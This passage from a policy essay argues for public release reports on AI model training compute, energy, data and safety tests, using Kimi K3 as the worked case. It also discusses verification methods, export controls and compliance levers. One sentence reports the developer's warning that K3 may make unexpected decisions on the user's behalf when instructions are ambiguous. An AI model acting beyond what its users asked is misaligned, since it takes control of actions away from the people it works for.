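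The Commission similarly calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable criterion for now. A pool of outside experts advised the Commission, and their reports include one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). The Act also provides ways to correct mistakes. Developers above the threshold can argue that their model isn't dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold.

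People who agree that the 10²⁵ threshold is out of date may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as those models improve. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital's network is still dangerous after a stronger one appears, and for someone worried about that kind of harm, the threshold should fall as training gets more efficient. Regulators could avoid the choice by relying more on tests of specific dangers, but then they would learn about many models only after they have been trained.

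Early warning matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones because nobody can undo the release. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro about five weeks after the weights came out, whereas Moonshot AI could have estimated K3's compute before training started. Compute is therefore a sensible trigger for notifying a regulator, but low compute is a much weaker reason for exempting a model like V4.1-Flash from the safety duties. The power to designate such models will help only if the AI Office has enough staff to find them.

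## What should a release report contain, and what are the objections?

Many developers already have to record their training compute and energy use for EU regulators, so a public disclosure norm would mostly require them to publish figures they have. Researchers, standards bodies and civil society groups have proposed such norms since 2019, and their lists of what to disclose overlap a good deal.

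### What the proposals have in common

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses, its training data and its test results for different groups of people. They didn't ask for compute or energy figures. The same year, Emma Strubell and colleagues asked researchers to report how long training took and how much a model's results depend on its settings, since a model that is sensitive to its settings needs more experiments. Roy Schwartz and colleagues suggested floating-point operations (FLOP) as a common measure of computational work.

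The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest list of what to report, with 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues define each one, note what counts and give an example of a good answer, so a company can use the index as a template. Islam and Zaman want developers to state what has changed since the previous model and which parts of its documentation still apply.

The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, a standard format for listing the contents of software. Version 3.0, from 2024, has fields for a model's limitations, a safety risk assessment, and the energy used to train, fine-tune and run the model. The same year, Open Future and Mozilla drafted a form for the EU's public summary of training data, on which developers would list their data sources and dataset sizes.

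The broader proposals all call for developers to describe their data and tests, and those concerned with resources all call for reporting compute or energy. They differ on development compute, which the index includes and the EU's form leaves out, and on whether the public or only a regulator should see the figures. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the lists aren't independent. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the index and the EU's form, and Islam and Zaman took their criteria from the index.

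### A minimum report, filled in for Kimi K3

A minimum report could have eleven lines. A blank in the table means that Moonshot AI gives no figure in K3's model card, launch post or technical report abstract. Two detailed summaries of the full report, Neurohive's review and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, contain no figure for these lines either.

| Item | Unit and precision | Kimi K3 | Can an outsider check it? |
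|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Three significant figures, with a list of the parts included | 2.78 trillion | Yes, from the weight files |
| Active parameters | Three significant figures, same parts | 104 billion | Yes, from the weight and configuration files |
| Training tokens | Tokens processed in each stage, two significant figures | Blank | No, only for rough consistency |
| Final-run compute | FLOP, two significant figures, with the method | Blank | Roughly, if the token count or GPU-hours are public |
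| Development compute | GPU-hours, one significant figure, with the period covered | Blank | No |
| Training hardware | Type and number of chips | Blank | No |
| Duration | Calendar days and GPU-hours, two significant figures | Blank | No |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, two significant figures, metered or estimated, with the overheads included | Blank | No |
| Inherited models and data | Name and version of each, and the tokens taken from it | Partly filled | Rarely |
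| Safety tests | Hazard, version tested, effort, comparison, outside testers, decision rule | Partly filled | Often, by running the tests again |
| License | Full text and a standard identifier | Text published | Yes |

Two significant figures are enough for most lines because rounding causes an error of at most about 5%, far below the 30% error that the European Commission accepts for compute. Rounding to one figure can cause an error of up to a third. Parameter counts should have three figures because the largest models are close in size (K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and MiniMax M4 has 2.74 trillion) and because labs can supply the number without extra work.

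Development compute is harder to measure. One experiment may benefit several models, and a lab has little reason to count the operations in a job that crashed. But the software that assigns jobs to chips records how long each job ran, so a lab should be able to report GPU-hours to one significant figure.

K3's line for inherited models is only partly filled in. According to Neurohive, specialist models from earlier Kimi generations generated K3's fine-tuning examples of agents at work, while the vision encoder started from random values. The summary omits how much text the older models generated. Moonshot AI documented this better in *Kimi K2.5*, which names K2 as the starting point and gives the number of tokens added.

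Moonshot AI did more on safety than the model card suggests. Neurohive reports that the company had K3 search for flaws in dozens of widely used products, including operating systems and databases. Human reviewers confirmed about 70% of the findings they checked, including 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities. K3 also wrote working exploits for 14 of 36 tasks, compared with 8 for GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI called these results a lower bound on K3's abilities. The summary doesn't say what result would have stopped the release, so it lacks a decision rule. The joint British and American test provides the outside testing that a release report should include, but only for cyberattacks.

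Moonshot AI also warns, in a short limitations section of the launch post, that K3 may "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions are ambiguous. The warning is useful to anyone who builds an agent with K3, but the company doesn't say how often this happens.

Six of the eleven lines are blank, and all six concern the resources used in training. Poor record-keeping is an unlikely explanation, because Moonshot AI reported the exact number of virtual machines it created for K3's training and evaluation (51,219,741), and *Kimi K2* gave a token count for the company's previous flagship.

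People fill such gaps with guesses. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a commenter assumed that K3 had 65 billion active parameters, and reasoned that compute grows with the square of the active count when a lab divides it optimally between parameters and data. On that reasoning, using 65 billion instead of the actual 104 billion makes the compute estimate too low by a factor of 2.6. Anyone can now correct the active count from the files, but a wrong guess about the number of training tokens could go uncorrected indefinitely.

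### Which lines depend on the lab's word?

An outsider with K3's files can check much more than its size. codepointer used the configuration file to work out which 24 of the 93 layers use full attention and how much memory those layers need per token. A lab can't misstate such details for long, because the model won't run with the wrong settings.

Outsiders can check many benchmark scores too. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Moonshot AI reported 67.5% with its own agent software, and K3 got 67.3% on the official leaderboard with a different program. But a report should include a date and version for each score. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of agents that use software tools, K3's score is 73.2% in the launch post and 76.5% in the model card published eleven days later. Moonshot AI doesn't explain the change on the card. The company may have improved the setup or rerun the test, and someone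 who tries to reproduce the score needs to know which.

Nobody can read token counts, GPU-hours or energy from the weights. What outsiders can do is compare the figures with one another, and this works better when a lab publishes several. Writer's entry in the 2024 index shows how. As Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, report, Writer said it had trained its Palmyra-X model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 GPU-hours, using 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP and 812 megawatt-hours. But

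1,024 × 74 × 24 ≈ 1.82 million GPU-hours

which is twice the number Writer gave. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. With 1.82 million GPU-hours, the compute figure implies a utilization of 40%, which is normal. With 910,000 it implies 80%, which is implausible. The chips and days are therefore probably right and the GPU-hours wrong, unless Writer used only half the chips at a time. A reader who had only the GPU-hours would have had no way to notice.

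This kind of check catches large or careless errors. Since utilization is normally between 30 and 50%, a lab could overstate its token count by half and the figure would still look plausible. Development compute can't be checked this way because there is no second figure to compare it with.

### What audits and verification research could add

An auditor could compare a lab's claims with its job records, chip purchases and electricity bills, and publish only a statement that the figures are right. This would protect the lab's secrets, but the auditor would have to trust that the lab had handed over records for every data center. Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. None of the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models is among them.

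Cloud providers keep their own records, which are harder for a lab to falsify. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments could get information about large training runs from these companies. A provider knows how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and roughly how much power they drew. It doesn't normally know how many tokens the customer processed or which jobs belonged to the final run. Provider records also don't help with a lab that owns its machines, as Mistral does, and checking a lab that rents from three providers would require records from all three.

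Researchers have looked for ways to verify the training itself. In "proof-of-learning", which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves the model at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An auditor picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy, and checks that the result is close to the next. If a share f of the intervals is fake and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one fake is

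1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 10% fakes and 30 checks, that comes to 96%.

Such a check would be affordable for K3. If pretraining took 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, repeating 1% of it on Nvidia H100 chips at 35% utilization would take about 160,000 GPU-hours, or $320,000 at $2 an hour. The lab would need to keep the saved copies, each at least 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and let the auditor work with its code and data.

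However, false records can pass this check. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so tiny rounding differences build up and the auditor has to allow for them. Other researchers soon used this tolerance to make false records that passed. In 2024, Megha Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from different types of Nvidia chip, which would remove the need for a tolerance, but their largest model had 117 million parameters, and K3 has over 20,000 times as many.

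Cryptographic proofs would let a lab show that it trained a model correctly without revealing the data, but they are much further from practical use. In a 2024 paper by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proving one training step took about 15 minutes for a network with 10 million parameters. K2's pretraining had roughly 230,000 steps, so even if K2 had been that small, proving them one after another would have taken more than six years.

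Both approaches are better at showing that a lab did the training it reports than at showing that it did nothing else. This matters because labs often have a reason to understate compute. A low figure makes a model look efficient and can keep it under a legal threshold. An inspector needs records of all the chips to find hidden experiments. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could match against the runs a lab had declared. That would require new chip firmware, a register of who owns the chips, and governments willing to let inspectors into data centers.

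For now, ordinary auditing is the more realistic way to check K3's blank lines, if Moonshot AI ever fills them in.

### Trade secrets and copyright

Competitors can learn something from a token count. Neurohive reports that Moonshot AI searched again for the best ratio of tokens to parameters when it designed K3. A rival that learned the ratio could skip some of those experiments.

But the developers of open-weight models already publish more valuable information. Anyone can copy K3's architecture from the files, and its technical report explains how Moonshot AI balanced the load among 896 experts. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces several of K3's components to DeepSeek's publications, and notes that K3 in turn cut the running time of DeepSeek's attention code by 55%. Labs that publish this much detail have evidently decided that they gain more from openness than they lose.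 The data recipe, meaning the share of each source and how the lab filtered it, is more sensitive, but the minimum report doesn't include it.

Copyright is a stronger reason not to disclose training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one lawsuit over its training data for $1.5 billion. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies met 7% of the criteria for access to training data in 2024, down from 20% the year before, and link this to the legal risk of revealing copyrighted, private or illegal material. Aleph Alpha, a German company, told the researchers that German copyright law required it to delete its training data after use.

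The risk of lawsuits does not justify withholding token counts, compute or energy use, since none of these figures reveal whose work is in the data. It does explain why labs resist naming their sources. Here the interests of labs and authors conflict, because a list that exposes a lab to lawsuits may be what an author needs to find out whether the lab used a book without permission.

### Chips, export controls and copied answers

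Chinese labs have a special reason to be vague about hardware. Renting chips abroad is politically sensitive, since American lawmakers voted in January 2026 for a bill to stop Chinese companies from doing so. In July 2026, the technology site Tom's Hardware collected the hints about hardware in Moonshot AI's launch post for K3. Moonshot tested K3's ability to speed up code on Nvidia's H200 and on a chip "from an alternative vendor" that it didn't name. Another test used the L20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sells in China. Moonshot didn't say in the post where the H200s were located.

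According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a more serious accusation, that Moonshot AI had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which are subject to export controls. A lab that disclosed having such chips could lose a supplier or face sanctions. A lab without them could answer the charge well by naming its hardware, but might still draw attention to a lawful supplier that Washington could cut off next.

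A lab in this position could publish compute and energy without the type of chip. Those two figures wouldn't reveal the chip, because normal differences in utilization change the FLOP per kilowatt-hour by more than the gap between chips. At 35% utilization, including overheads, an H100 performs roughly 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour and a GB200 roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸. The public would lose the cross-check against GPU-hours, and researchers would find it harder to judge whether export controls work, which some labs and governments would presumably prefer.

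The line for inherited models raises a similar problem. Tom's Hardware reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI of using 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to train its models. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had also trained K3 on the best answers from Claude Fable 5. A total token count could neither confirm nor refute this, because even at 10,000 tokens each, 3.4 million exchanges would come to 34 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what K2 was trained on. Only a list of the models that supplied training text would address the accusation, and a lab that had broken another company's terms would have a strong reason to leave that company's model off the list.

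Disclosure rules don't adequately address either point when a lab has something to hide. Requiring a signed statement would at least mean that, if the truth came out later, the lab would have made a false claim rather than just stayed silent.

### Small developers and rented computers

A requirement that takes a large company a day to meet could be a real burden for a university group. The 2024 edition of the full transparency index took about five months from the first invitations to the final answers. Eleven lines are much less work, and small organizations have managed the hardest of them. Ai2, a nonprofit, has published the most complete accounts of energy and development compute, while most of the richest companies publish neither.

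Cost matters most for safety tests. Altering a model to find out the worst it can do is expensive, and makes little sense for a small model that is weaker than many already available. A sensible rule would require this test only for models above a compute threshold or after worrying results on cheaper tests. Someone who fine-tunes another lab's model should have to report only the added training and point to the original documents for the rest.

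Labs that rent chips may not know how much electricity they used, but they can estimate it from the GPU-hours they paid for. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave its training energy as a range, 570 to 760 megawatt-hours, which is still usable for comparing models. A lab could also ask for meter readings when it next negotiates a contract. Until then, labeling the figure "estimated" and listing the assumptions would be enough.

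### Would disclosure rules penalize open models?

Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter in July 2026 urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. People who share that view might worry that a heavy reporting duty would act as a restriction. If publishing the weights triggered the duty, a lab could avoid it by keeping the model closed, and the public would have less information than before.

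The answer is to use the same trigger for open-weight and closed models, such as training compute or commercial release. Developers of closed models would then have more to add, since they often keep even the parameter count secret. Open-weight models should need only one extra item, a test of what an altered copy can do, because the developer can't withdraw the weights after release. IBM signed the letter and has the highest score in the history of the transparency index, which suggests that a company can support open models and still disclose a lot.

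### Ranges, delays and confidential reports

A lab could address some of these objections without full secrecy by publishing some figures as ranges, publishing them after a delay, or giving them only to a regulator.

Ranges work well if they are narrow enough. The EU's top category for training data, "more than 10 trillion tokens", is nearly useless for current models. Ranges whose upper limit is twice the lower limit would be much more useful. If Moonshot AI put K3 between 16 and 32 trillion tokens, outsiders could estimate its pretraining compute at between 1.0 and 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rivals would still not know the exact ratio of tokens to parameters. However, such a range would be too imprecise to check a claim like K3's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency.

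A delay protects a recipe while it is new, but the information then arrives after most people have made their decisions. With a six-month delay, K3's figures would come out in late January 2027, more than two months after the release of its successor, K3.1 Pro. That would matter little to historians and researchers who study trends, but the figures would be almost useless to a company choosing a model or a government worried about a particular release. Safety results and licenses should therefore never be delayed.

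Confidential reports suit information about hardware suppliers and detailed lists of data, because publishing these could do the most harm to the lab. But the public then has to rely on the regulator's competence, since outsiders can't spot a mistake like the one in Writer's GPU-hours. The labs with the most sensitive information may also be the least willing to report it. A Chinese company that fears American sanctions, for example, has little reason to tell a European agency which chips it used.

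For tokens and final-run compute, a range on the day of release and exact figures a year later would be a reasonable compromise.

### What would make labs comply?

The 2024 transparency index provides the best evidence that asking companies for information can get them to disclose it. Bommasani and colleagues invited 19 companies to submit reports, and the 14 that did revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Six gave new figures for compute, four for training time, four for energy and two for carbon emissions. Across all companies, 51% of the compute criteria were met, compared with 17% in 2023. AI21 Labs' total score rose by 50 points and OpenAI's by one.

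The effect didn't last. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its compute, energy and emissions the next year, and far fewer companies agreed to take part. The five large American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain nothing from a very high one.

An index may mainly influence the companies it names. Bommasani and colleagues point to a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that face-analysis software from three companies worked much worse for some groups of people than for others. A year later, those three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies left out of the first audit had gaps about as large as the original ones. Moonshot AI and MiniMax have never had a transparency score, so adding them would be an easy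 way to test whether being named changes what a company discloses.

**Customers.** The four companies in the 2025 index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, and the other nine averaged 29. Pressure from business customers probably explains part of the gap, though three of the four also have fairly small models, and the fourth, Amazon, scored only 39. Governments could apply the same pressure as buyers. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain a model card or similar document when they buy a language model, and an agency could also ask for compute and energy figures. Buyers have less leverage over developers of open-weight models, because users can download the models without signing a contract, but companies that host K3 for public bodies would have to pass the questions on to Moonshot AI.

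**Model-hosting platforms.** Hugging Face could reach nearly every developer of open-weight models by adding required fields to its upload form. Optional fields have achieved little. The site has long had an optional field for carbon emissions, but in 2023 Joel Castaño and colleagues found figures for only 1,417 models, under 1% of the total. Even a completed field can be uninformative. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* (2026) notes that K3's license field reads "other". The site could start by showing blank fields as "not disclosed" next to the parameter count. This would cause developers only some embarrassment, while a strict requirement might drive some of them to a rival platform.

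Epoch AI could make its estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai only because the two companies had to disclose their spending when they went public. Figures in these filings deserve more trust than those in a launch post, because misleading investors can bring legal penalties. But they cover a whole company over a year or so, are given in money rather than FLOP, and don't exist for companies that remain private.

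**Law.** Voluntary measures work best on companies that already want to look open, so filling the remaining blanks will probably require a legal duty to disclose. Wan and colleagues report that lawmakers drew on the first edition of the transparency index for the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. The easiest next step would be to make the compute and energy entries in the EU's existing form public, since labs that have completed it would have almost nothing more to do. The EU could require the same two figures from developers that haven't signed the code of practice, such as Moonshot AI.
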